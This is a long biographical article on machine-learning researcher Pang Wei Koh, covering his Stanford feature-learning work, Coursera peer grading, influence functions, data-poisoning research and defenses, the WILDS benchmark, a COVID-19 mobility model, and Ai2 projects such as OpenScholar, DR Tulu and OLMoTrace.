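# Pang Wei Koh: Career from Stanford and Coursera to the University of Washington and Ai2

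## Who is Pang Wei Koh, and how did he go from Stanford to Coursera and back?

Pang Wei Koh is a machine-learning researcher who works on making AI systems reliable. He is an assistant professor at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering (the Allen School) and has a research post at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded in 2014. His biography for a 2024 Schmidt Sciences fellowship also lists him as a Singapore AI Visiting Professor, with best paper awards at ICML, KDD and ACL. He won the ICML award in 2017 for work from his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang. Before the doctorate, he was the third employee of Coursera, the online-course company.

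A machine-learning model learns from examples called training data. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. Much of Koh's research is about how this process can go wrong. MIT Technology Review's 2022 profile, *Pang Wei KOH*, describes the systems he studies as "powerful and yet brittle." One source of trouble is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a model trained on one hospital's scans may misread another's. Another is data poisoning, in which someone deliberately harms a model by inserting corrupted examples into its training data.

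### Stanford

Koh's homepage lists a bachelor's and a master's degree from Stanford, with Andrew Ng and Daphne Koller as his advisers. Ng and Koller, who were computer science professors there, went on to found Coursera, his first employer. Neither the homepage nor the Schmidt Sciences biography gives dates for the degrees, and the biography leaves out the master's. The best evidence for the timing is his undergraduate honors thesis, from 2012.

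The earliest paper listed on Koh's Stanford page is "Lower bound on the time complexity of local adiabatic evolution" (*Physical Review A*, 2006), a quantum-computing paper with Zhenghao Chen and Zhao Yan. It is six years older than the thesis, so he very likely wrote it before he came to Stanford. An adiabatic algorithm starts with a quantum system in its lowest-energy state and changes the conditions slowly enough that the system stays in the lowest state, which at the end encodes the answer. In the local version, the speed of the change varies. *Quantum Search by Local Adiabatic Evolution*, by other researchers, showed that this cuts the time for searching N unsorted items from the order of N to the order of √N. Koh and his co-authors instead studied the least time that such a computation needs. Chen remained a co-author for the next decade, through Koh's work in Ng's group and into his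 biology papers.

In 2010 and 2011 Koh co-wrote four papers with Ng, all on neural networks or on what researchers then called unsupervised feature learning. A feature is a number computed from the raw input, such as how strongly a patch of a photograph resembles a vertical edge. Engineers used to design features by hand. Feature-learning algorithms find them in unlabeled data, but many of these algorithms were awkward to use. The sparse restricted Boltzmann machine, for example, had up to half a dozen settings to tune. *Sparse Filtering*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2011, described an algorithm with only one, the number of features to learn. Koh contributed to this work as the second of five authors, but Jiquan Ngiam, the first author, led it.

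The method works on a table with one row per feature and one column per example. Each entry is a weighted sum of the example's raw values, or, in the experiments, very nearly the absolute value of that sum. The algorithm has to find the weights.

1. Divide each row by its length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares. Every feature now has the same overall activity across the data.
2. Divide each column by its length. Every example is now a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1.
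3. Add up the absolute values of all the entries, and change the weights so as to make this total as small as possible.

The third step favors sparse descriptions, in which only a few features are active for any one example. If there are F features, a column of length 1 has the smallest possible sum, 1, when a single entry is non-zero, and the largest, √F, when all the entries are equal. Here is the arithmetic for two features and two images, A and B:

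| | Raw A | Raw B | Step 1, A | Step 1, B | Step 2, A | Step 2, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.78 |

The total is about 2.4. Image A contributes 1, the minimum, but image B activates both features and contributes 1.4. If the weights change so that feature 1 no longer responds to B, the total falls to 2, the lowest possible, and each feature responds to only one image.

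The row step prevents a degenerate solution in which the same features are always on. Ngiam and colleagues also wanted each feature to be active for only a few examples, since otherwise it would not help to tell examples apart. The objective doesn't enforce this directly, but they argue that sparse columns contain many zeros and that equally active features must share those zeros about equally, so each row has many zeros too. This isn't quite a proof, because a feature that is mildly active everywhere can have the same total activity as one with a few large spikes, but they did observe sparse rows in practice.

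On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a simple classifier using features learned by sparse filtering was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% using raw pixels and 51.5% using features from k-means clustering, a competing method. When Ngiam and colleagues kept the normalization but set the weights at random, accuracy was 50.2%, so most of the gain over raw pixels came from the architecture and only about three points from the learning. On TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, sparse filtering identified speech sounds with 75.7% accuracy, slightly below the 76.8% of sparse coding, an older method. It had a clearer advantage in speed, running at least four times as fast as sparse coding on color image patches of 32 by 32 pixels. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (Zennaro and Chen, 2018) analyzed the method theoretically after this kind of feature learning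 had become less popular.

For his honors thesis, Koh moved from Ng's subject to Koller's. He wrote the thesis, "Identifying genetic drivers of cancer morphology", with Koller and the pathologist Andrew Beck. Morphology here means how the cells and tissue in a tumor look. The research won several awards, including the Ernest Walton Medal for Computer Science, which the President of Ireland presents. The medal appears in *Annex B*, an undated document from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) that contains a short biography of Koh.

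### Coursera

By the time of that biography, Koh was working for his two advisers at Coursera, which offers massive open online courses (MOOCs). These were university classes that anyone with an internet connection could join, free at the time. In *A Triple Milestone*, an October 2013 post on Coursera's blog, Ng recalled that two years earlier he and four Stanford students had just put the first two courses online. He did not name the students, so it is unclear whether Koh was one of them. No source gives a date for Koh's hiring, but as the third employee he must have joined close to the start, in late 2011 or in 2012, around the time of his thesis.

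Koh's first job at Coursera was Director of Partnerships and Course Operations. According to the IMDA biography, he built the team that took the company from one partner institution to more than 100 in two years. Coursera's announcements support the numbers. Its press release *Berklee College of Music Brown Columbia Emory Hebrew University of Jerusalem* (2012) reports that 17 universities joined in September 2012, for a total of 33. Another 29 followed in February 2013, according to Coursera's *More Than 90 New Courses From the World's Top Educational Institutions Available* (2013). On October 24, 2013, the company added 13 more and reached 107, as reported in The Next Web's *Coursera partners with 13 new institutions to pass 100 total* (2013). Koh's own contribution is harder to judge, because he had a team and universities were keen to join in those years.

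He then moved to product work, leading development of Coursera's tools for universities. The date of the move is uncertain, but it was no later than August 6, 2014, when the Infocomm Development Authority of Singapore (IDA, 2014) quoted him as Head of Product Management for University Product. He was commenting on the launch of a ten-month data-science program for working professionals in Singapore, which combined online classes from Johns Hopkins University with weekly meetings in person. Koh called the courses "good complements to a traditional university education", a modest claim by the standards of the MOOC boom.

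### A study of grading by classmates

Koh kept publishing while at Coursera, and one of his papers addressed a problem the company had to solve. In 2012, a computer could mark a multiple-choice quiz for 30,000 people but not a design project, and no university could hire enough graders. *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* (Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues, 2013) tested whether students could grade one another. Koh was the second of eight authors and listed both Stanford and Coursera as his affiliations.

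The setting was a free course on interaction design, which ran in the spring and again in the fall of 2012 with five assignments each time. After each deadline, the staff graded about a dozen submissions. Students first practiced on some of these, comparing their marks with the staff's, until their marks were close or they had graded five. Each student then graded five classmates' submissions, followed by their own. The staff had also graded one of the five, but the students didn't know which. A student's grade was the median of the peer grades, or the student's own mark if that was higher by less than 5%.

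Over the two runs, staff graded 99 submissions. Students had also marked these, with a median of 160 assessments per submission, so Kulkarni and colleagues could draw five of the student marks at random, compare their median with the staff grade, and repeat this 1,000 times.

| | Spring 2012 | Fall 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who submitted work | 2,673 | 3,203 |
| Peer median within 5% of staff grade | 34.0% | 42.9% |
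| Peer median within 10% of staff grade | 56.9% | 65.5% |

Across all 5,876 students, the correlation between peer and staff grades was 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Before the second run, the team rewrote the grading instructions that had caused the most disagreement, which probably explains the improvement, though there was no control group. The team did use a control group to test a smaller change, which was telling students whether they had graded too high or too low last time. Among 756 students, those who were told had an average error of 6.77%, against 7.74% for the rest.

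Staff don't agree perfectly with each other either, which matters when judging the 43% of grades within 5%. In a third run of the course, three staff members graded each of 50 submissions, and all their grades fell within 5% of the assignment grade in only 28% of cases. For peer graders in the second run, the figure was 4%. Individual students' grades were thus much noisier than staff grades, and taking the median made them usable. Going from five graders to eleven raised the share of grades within 5% by only 3.8 percentage points.

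Some errors were systematic. Students rated their own work about 7% higher than the staff did. They also graded classmates from their own country 3.6% higher than other classmates, even though they could not see names. Perhaps they better understood designs made for places like home, or guessed where the work came from; the study did not establish which.

Kulkarni and colleagues concluded that the method was accurate enough for a pass/fail course but not for letter grades, because about 40% of assignments were graded a full letter off. They estimated that more than 75% of students got a course grade within 5% of what the staff would have given, since errors on separate assignments tend to cancel out. That estimate assumes the errors are independent. If classmates consistently misjudge a student's style, the errors in that student's grades won't cancel out, so the true figure could be lower.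 By June 2013, 79 Coursera courses used the technique.

### Back to research

According to his homepage, Koh next worked in computational biology, first with Anshul Kundaje at Stanford and later at Calico Life Sciences. Google created Calico in 2013 to study aging and age-related diseases, and Koller also went there after leaving Coursera, according to the Computer History Museum's *Daphne Koller*.

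The sentence has no dates, but other sources narrow down the timing. Koh was still at Coursera in August 2014. *Pang Wei Koh*, a 2018 Facebook Research fellowship page, lists him as a third-year doctoral student, so he began the doctorate in 2015 or 2016. He probably did the biology before then, in which case it took a year or two at most. He may also have continued some of it in his first years as a doctoral student, since the papers came out in 2016 and 2017.

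Kundaje is a co-author on three of them. Koh was the third of 23 authors on a 2016 paper in *Cell* about how stem cells turn into bone, heart and related tissues. He shared first authorship on the other two. One, published in *Scientific Data* in 2016, is an atlas of gene activity in the same developing tissues. The other, written with Emma Pierson and published in 2017, is the closest to his later work. It uses neural networks to clean up noisy data from ChIP-seq, a laboratory method used here to map chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. The paper on his publication list that best fits Calico's subject did not come out until 2019. It presents a method for estimating how fast people age from data that capture each person just once, and Koller is a co-author.

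## What did Koh do in his PhD, and what won the ICML 2017 award?

Koh worked on his doctorate at Stanford from 2015 or 2016 until 2022. His thesis, *Reliable machine learning in the wild* (Koh, 2022), starts from the observation that a model can do well on average and still fail particular groups of people, or fail under distribution shift. Princeton University's notice for a talk of the same name (2022) shows that he was still a student on March 17 of that year.

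His adviser, Percy Liang, has worked on natural language processing and on the robustness and interpretability of models. According to Stanford, Liang is a strong proponent of reproducibility and created CodaLab, a platform where researchers share code and data. Koh and Liang posted the experiments from their first joint paper there. In 2018 Facebook gave Koh a research fellowship. The fellowship page describes his subject as making models interpretable and reliable, "especially in biomedical applications", which fits his earlier work in computational biology.

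### Influence functions

That first paper, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, became the best-known part of the thesis. Koh and Liang (2017) set out to find which training examples are responsible for a given prediction, and the paper won the Best Paper Award at ICML (2017).

Most earlier work on explaining predictions treated the trained model as fixed and examined the input, for instance which pixels of a photograph mattered. Koh and Liang instead asked how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing or slightly different. The direct way to find out is to delete the example and retrain the model, but doing this for every example in one of their datasets would mean training 55,000 times.

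An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s for small problems (one study from 1980 had 24 data points and 10 parameters). It takes two ingredients from calculus. The gradient of the loss on an example lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter goes up. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the average loss over the training data curves around the fitted parameters. With n training examples, the estimated effect of removing example z is

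change in parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g(z)

where g(z) is the gradient on z and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.

Training ends where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Without z, the remaining gradients no longer balance, so the parameters have to move until they do, and the curvature determines how far that is. An example therefore has a lot of influence if the model fits it badly, or if it pulls the parameters in a direction that the other examples barely constrain. To get from the parameters to a particular prediction, multiply by the gradient on the test example:

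change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × g(test) · H⁻¹ g(z)

If the result is positive, removing z would make the model worse on the test example, so z was helpful.

Here is the smallest useful case. The model is a single number θ, the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each data point x is ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 4. To estimate the effect of removing the 10:

1. The gradient on the 10 is θ − x = 4 − 10 = −6.
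2. Each example's loss has a second derivative of 1, so the average is also 1, and so is its inverse.
3. The estimated change is ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, which moves θ from 4 to 2.5.

Refitting to 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, so the formula's estimated change of −1.5 is only three quarters of the true change, −2. The formula falls short because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, and a quarter of that curvature comes from the 10. The other three examples supply only ¾ of it, and dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the correct change of −2. Koh and Liang's derivation drops this correction because it hardly matters when one example is a tiny part of the data. For a mean, the estimate falls short by a fraction 1/n, which is 25% here but about 0.002% with 55,000 examples.

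The Hessian of a real model is hard to compute and invert. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and inverting it takes even more computation. Koh and Liang avoided computing the full matrix. For one example, a known algorithm can multiply the Hessian by any vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. They used such products to approximate the one vector they needed, H⁻¹ g(test). The method takes v = g(test) as the first estimate s, then repeatedly replaces s with v + s − Hs. If H were the number 0.5 and v were 1, the estimates would be 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2, which is 1 divided by 0.5. (The method requires scaling the loss so that the curvature is at most 1.) To save more time, each step uses the curvature of one randomly chosen training example in place of the full H, and the final estimate is an average over several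 runs. After that, each training example requires only its own gradient and one multiplication.

Koh and Liang checked the estimates against actual retraining. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Ten runs of 5,000 steps were enough, fewer steps in total than there were training examples. A small convolutional neural network was a harder test because the formula assumes that the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl) and that training has reached the bottom, and neither was true of the network. Koh and Liang added a small constant, called damping, to the curvature matrix (the Hessian) to make it invertible. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples. But this network had only 2,616 parameters, and critics later focused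 on whether the result would hold for larger ones.

The remaining experiments tested uses of the method. In one, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training set had 20,000 patients, including 24 children, 3 of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving 4 children, 3 of them readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the 4 children in the training set had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest. The model's coefficients would not have revealed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. Koh and Liang had planted the fault and knew where to look, but this kind of fault is realistic.

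In another experiment, they mislabeled 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and simulated a person checking the emails one by one. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking at random or starting with those with the highest loss.

The formula also estimates how a small change to a training image would affect a prediction, so an attacker could use it to choose a change that causes an error. Koh and Liang tested this on a classifier that told dogs from fish and got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of the 591, they looked for invisibly small changes to the training images that would make the retrained model get that test image wrong.

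| Training images changed, out of 1,800 | Test predictions flipped, out of 591 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | all but one |

To Koh and Liang's knowledge, nobody had shown this before for an otherwise accurate neural network. Retraining only the network's last layer made the attack somewhat easier, and they expected attacks to be harder with more training data.

### Criticism and later use

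Koh and Liang left open what happens when a whole group of examples is removed, such as all the patients from one hospital. The four-number example suggests that the estimate gets worse as the group grows. For a mean, it falls short by the fraction of the data removed, so if half the data were removed, the estimate would be only half the true change. Koh studied this question in "On the accuracy of influence functions for measuring group effects" (NeurIPS 2019), sharing first authorship with Kai-Siang Ang and Hubert Teo. They found that the estimates for large groups often had large errors but still correlated well with the true effects, which made the estimates more useful for ranking groups than for measuring their effects. They also showed that this correlation need not hold in general.

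Those experiments used models with convex losses. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi found the estimates much less reliable for deep networks. They compared the estimates with the results of retraining on networks of increasing size, beginning with one small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. They did reproduce a good match on a small MNIST network like Koh and Liang's, so the dispute is about how far that result extends.

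Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, agreed that the estimates often fail to predict the results of retraining, but interpreted the failure differently. A neural network has many good solutions, and retraining from scratch may reach a different one for reasons largely unrelated to the missing example. If the original training stopped early, retraining can also change the model simply by running longer. Bae and colleagues defined another target, the result of removing the example while keeping the parameters and the other predictions close to those of the existing model. Influence functions approximated this target well, and for most networks the remaining errors were at least ten times smaller than the differences between this target and retraining from scratch. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the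 Fragility of Influence Functions*, also suspected that the procedures for checking the estimates caused some of the apparent fragility.

The new target is adequate for someone searching for mislabeled examples, who needs a good ranking. But Basu and colleagues' objection still applies if someone wants to know how a model would behave if a company retrained it without a certain source.

Later applications have mostly been of the first kind. In 2023, Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters to study which training texts shaped an answer. They used an approximation of the Hessian that needs less computation. CSAuthors, a bibliography site, lists two 2025 papers with "influence" in the title that Koh co-wrote. One, led by Rui Qiao and presented at the ICLR conference, uses influence to reweight training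 examples so that a model does better on neglected groups. The method retrains only the last layer, which is a convex problem, so it avoids the main objection. The other, *ICONS*, led by Xindi Wu, selects training data for models that handle images and text. A model trained on the selected 20% of the data performed 98.6% as well as one trained on all of it. OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool that Koh also worked on, uses a simpler method, searching the training data for exact matches with a model's output.

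### Poisoned data, new hospitals and bird wings

The attack on the dog and fish classifier altered existing images. Koh and Jacob Steinhardt also studied data poisoning by an attacker who adds examples. Koh's own publication list marks them as equal first authors of both papers they wrote on this with Liang. "Certified defenses for data poisoning attacks" (NeurIPS 2017) gives an approximate upper limit on the damage that a broad family of attacks can do when the defender removes outliers before training, under assumptions such as a large enough dataset. Two image datasets were fairly safe, but adding 3% poisoned data could raise the error on a set of film reviews from 12% to 23%. "Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses", published in a journal in 2021, showed that several common filters fail against an attacker who plans for them, so stopping one attack is weak evidence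 that a filter is safe. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

Most distribution shifts involve no attacker. With Shiori Sagawa, another of Liang's students, Koh first worked on models that are accurate on average but inaccurate for some groups, often because they rely on a shortcut. A bird classifier may learn that water in the background means a waterbird, and fail on waterbirds photographed on land. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), trains a model to reduce the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. This had no effect by itself on large networks, because they can fit every training example in every group. It raised accuracy for the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks when combined with stronger regularization, which limits how closely the model fits the training data. Sagawa and Koh shared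 first authorship of that paper (ICLR 2020) and of WILDS (ICML 2021), a benchmark by 23 authors with Koh listed first. WILDS collects datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, new camera locations or later years. In its tumor-detection task, a model is trained on tissue images from three hospitals and tested on images from another. Accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the original hospitals and 70.3% at the unfamiliar one. Special training methods, including group DRO, did no better there than ordinary training. Koh concluded in his thesis that researchers need to develop and test methods on real applications, since success on artificial shifts had not carried over.

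"Concept bottleneck models" (ICML 2020) also dealt with explaining predictions. Koh, listed first of seven authors, shared first authorship with Thao Nguyen and Yew Siang Tang. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that a person would recognize, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray or the wing color of a bird, and then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that entry and get a new estimate of how severe the arthritis is. On X-rays and bird photographs, these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and they improved considerably when people corrected the concepts. However, somebody has to choose the concepts and label them in the training data.

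### The COVID-19 model

Koh's most widely publicized work as a student was in epidemiology. "Mobility network models of COVID-19 explain inequities and inform reopening" appeared online in *Nature* in November 2020. Serina Chang, Emma Pierson and Koh, listed in that order, shared first authorship of the seven-author paper. Pierson had already worked with Koh on his biology papers. The last author was Jure Leskovec, a Stanford computer scientist who advised Chang and later sat on Koh's thesis committee.

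The team used anonymized cellphone location data to estimate the hourly movements of 98 million people between their neighborhoods and about 553,000 places, such as restaurants, gyms and shops, in ten large US metropolitan areas in the spring of 2020. They ran a standard epidemic model with only three adjustable parameters on this network, and it fit the case counts well. A small share of the places accounted for most of the predicted infections at them. In the Chicago area, 10% of places accounted for 85%. Limiting each place there to 20% of its maximum occupancy cut predicted new infections by more than 80% and visits by 42%. The model also reproduced the higher infection rates in poorer neighborhoods from movement alone, because people there could not cut their trips as much and visited more crowded places. These results are model estimates, not traced infections, and the phone data cover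 some settings, such as nursing homes, poorly.

A follow-up paper adapted the model for the Virginia Department of Health, with a dashboard that projected infections for different levels of visits to five kinds of places. The paper won a best paper award in the applied track of KDD 2021, a data-mining conference. Koh had a smaller part in it, as seventh of 12 authors. UVA Biocomplexity Institute's *Team Science Yields Prize-Winning Paper Outlining How to Curtail Spread of COVID-19* credits Chang and Leskovec with creating the underlying model, though the *Nature* paper gives Pierson and Koh equal credit with Chang.

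MIT Technology Review named Koh one of its Innovators Under 35 for Asia Pacific in 2022, partly for his work on COVID-19 and influence functions. The magazine overstated the COVID-19 work by describing it as the first to demonstrate that social distancing was effective. Other researchers had published estimates of the effect of lockdowns in *Nature* in June 2020, five months earlier. The magazine also described the work as the first to compute risk scores for different types of places, which is closer to what the model added.

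## What does Koh do at the University of Washington and Ai2?

Koh became an assistant professor at the University of Washington in 2022 or 2023. MIT Technology Review's 2022 profile describes him as a doctoral student and incoming assistant professor, and a Singapore Conference on AI biography dated December 4, 2023 describes him as an assistant professor. No source gives the exact starting date, and his homepage lists no job between his doctorate and the professorship.

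In the fall of 2025, Koh taught a course with Sewoong Oh, a professor at the Allen School. On the University of Washington course page, he lists his fields as machine learning and natural language processing, with recent work on biomedical uses of language models. He also tells students that he spent a year in a genomics lab before graduate school.

Koh calls himself a research scientist at Ai2 on his homepage, while Schmidt Sciences calls him a "visiting research scientist". These are probably the same post, since his main job is at the university. His Singapore AI Visiting Professorship is missing from the 2023 biography, so he most likely received it later. It is unclear what the position involves, but Koh comes from Singapore and published six papers with Bryan Low or Bryan Hooi of the National University of Singapore between 2023 and 2025.

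His research group says it aims to make AI systems "more useful, responsible, and reliable in the real world", for example to speed up science or give everyone access to medical advice. In early 2026 it had seven doctoral students. Koh was the sole adviser of Scott Geng and shared the supervision of the other six. He advised Jacqueline He and Rulin Shao with Luke Zettlemoyer, Zhiyuan Zeng and Joseph Lee with Hannaneh Hajishirzi, Ian Magnusson with Noah Smith, and Rui Xin with Oh. All four co-advisers are professors at the university, and Hajishirzi and Smith also had senior roles at Ai2. These overlaps make it hard to separate Koh's work from theirs. The order of authors helps a little, because machine learning papers usually list the people who did most of the work first and those who supervised it last.

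### OpenScholar

Much of the group's work is on retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents to use in their answers. An ordinary language model answers from its parameters, so its claims are hard to trace to a source, and it has no information from after its training. With retrieval, readers can check the sources, and developers can add new documents without retraining the model.

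Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, applied this to questions about scientific literature. Akari Asai led the project. Koh was 24th of 25 authors and one of three contacts for the paper, and his students He and Shao shared second place. The collection that OpenScholar searches has 45 million open-access papers, cut into 234 million passages of up to 250 words. That is only about five passages per paper, so it can't include the full text of most of them. The system answers a question in five steps:

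1. Search. A program has already converted each passage into a list of numbers, such that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and picks the 100 closest passages. It then adds abstracts from Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for papers, and results from a web search of academic sites.
2. Rank. A second model reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is. This is more accurate than comparing lists of numbers but too slow to do for the whole collection. Citation counts also affect the score, and no paper can supply more than three passages.
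3. Draft. A language model writes an answer from the best passages, marking which passage supports which claim.
4. Revise. The model writes up to three comments on its draft and deals with them one at a time. If a comment points out missing material, the model searches again.
5. Check citations. The model looks for claims that need a source and don't have one, and adds a citation from the passages.

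The same model writes the answer, criticizes it and checks the citations, so it can miss its own mistakes. The team also ran the whole process with a 70-billion-parameter model on questions drawn from paper abstracts, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results.

To test the system, the team collected 2,967 questions from experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Experts also wrote 208 long answers, spending about an hour on each. The small model's answers were 5% more correct than those of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. GPT-4o without search invented citations in 78 to 90% of cases, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as the experts'. Adding the OpenScholar process to GPT-4o raised its correctness by 12%, which is a fairer comparison because a model without search has to cite from memory.

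Sixteen scientists also compared answers from AI systems with 108 written by experts:

| System | How often scientists preferred it to the expert |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 32% |
| OpenScholar with the small model | 51% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% |

The 51% figure is essentially a tie. It also appears in the University of Washington press release *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), which covers the version that *Nature* published in February 2026. Scientists preferred the AI answers largely because they covered more ground, so the preference doesn't show that those answers had fewer errors. All these comparisons are with models from 2024, which are well behind those of late 2026.

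According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar led to the report-writing feature in Asta, the institute's research assistant, and its developers extended the approach in DR Tulu.

### DR Tulu

OpenScholar follows a fixed sequence of steps, while DR Tulu, released in November 2025, is an agent, meaning that the model chooses each step itself. It can search the web, search for scholarly papers or open a page, and it continues until it has enough to answer. The instructions in *DR Tulu* (2025) require it to back every non-trivial claim with text it has found and to mark exactly which words each source supports. Koh's student Shao shares first authorship with Asai, Shannon Shen and Hamish Ivison. Koh is listed last of the 21 authors, the usual place for the senior supervisor, which he does not occupy on the other projects described here.

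*DeepStress* (2026) summarizes the training as having two stages. The model first learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then by reinforcement learning, in which it tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A research report has no single right answer to check against, so the developers scored reports with rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer to a particular question.

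The reinforcement learning method, called GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the average. Suppose the model answers a medical question four times, and each answer can earn one point for naming the largest trial and one for reporting its side effects. All four answers name the trial, but only one reports the side effects. The scores are 2, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 1.25, so the best answer is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. Without the first criterion, the scores would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the differences from the average would be the same. The model therefore learns nothing from a criterion that every answer meets. Once all the answers report the side effects too, the model stops learning from this question.

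DR Tulu addresses this by changing the rubrics during training. New criteria come from the model's recent answers and can include facts it has just found, so the rubrics continue to separate better answers from worse ones. On four benchmarks of long answers, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model clearly beat earlier open research agents and matched or beat commercial ones.

Other researchers can run the model themselves because its weights are public. For instance, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) compared it with GPT-5.4 and another agent, allowing each at most 15 tool calls per question. In the same study, people tried the public demo on questions from their own research. The demo can't handle follow-up questions, so anyone dissatisfied with an answer had to rewrite the question and start again.

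A successor, DR Tulu 2, came out on December 1, 2026, with Zijian Chen as first author and Koh as eighth of 12. It mainly addresses cost. Search fees for the original came to about $5,000 per training run, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, and limits on the number of searches slowed training. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced the live web with a local copy of the pages the agent was likely to need. An existing agent explores a collection of documents, starting from as few as 100 names, facts or user questions, and writes research questions with grading criteria. The system then predicts what an agent would search for when answering them and downloads the matching pages once.

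| | Training on the live web | Training in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Average time spent waiting for searches, per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |

Before training, accuracy was 27.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude only that training in simulation is no worse. They were surprised to find that using a weaker search engine during training produced a better agent, because the agent learned to keep searching. The final model has 4 billion parameters and averaged 49.3 on ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent. It came within 0.9 points of a general model nearly 100 times its size.

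### Olmo and OLMoTrace

Ai2 releases the weights, training data and code for its main language models, called Olmo. Most companies that release a model's weights keep its training data private. Koh is one of many authors on several Olmo papers, including those for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 (both 2025). The Olmo 3 paper names more than 60 people, including five of his doctoral students. Hajishirzi co-led the project, and no source credits Koh with leading any of the models.

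Open training data made OLMoTrace possible. This tool shows which parts of an Olmo model's answer appear word for word in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Jiacheng Liu led the work, and Koh was 25th of 31 authors.

Reading that much text for every answer would take far too long. Instead, the tool uses an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. If the training data were just "to be or not to be", the sorted list would be:

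- be
- be or not to be
- not to be
- or not to be
- to be
- to be or not to be

Now suppose an answer contains "to be happy". In alphabetical order this belongs between the last two entries. The longest match must be with one of those two neighbors, and here it is "to be". Finding the right place means repeatedly halving the list, and about 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. The tool does this for every starting point in the answer at once, and then goes through five steps:

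1. It keeps the longest matches, leaving out any that lie inside a longer match or run past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, which are usually long or contain rare words. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests, would keep at most 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match.
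4. It merges matches that overlap, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words fit the user's question and the model's answer.

The slowest part, steps 1 to 3, took 4.46 seconds on average. The documents it found were often only loosely related to the answer. The top-ranked document scored an average of 1.82 out of 3 for relevance, as rated by GPT-4o.

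In one example, a model solved a competition math problem, and OLMoTrace found a step of the calculation word for word in the training data. This match doesn't establish that the model learned the step from that document, because it only shows that the same words occur in both places. The influence functions in Koh's 2017 paper estimate the effect of removing a training example. If thousands of documents contain a sentence, removing one of them would probably change nothing, but OLMoTrace could still display that document. A document that states the same fact in other words, or in another language, might have influenced the model a lot and never appear. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true. They chose matching because influence functions need too much computation for trillions of tokens.

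Rewording also causes problems in practice. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many other programs.

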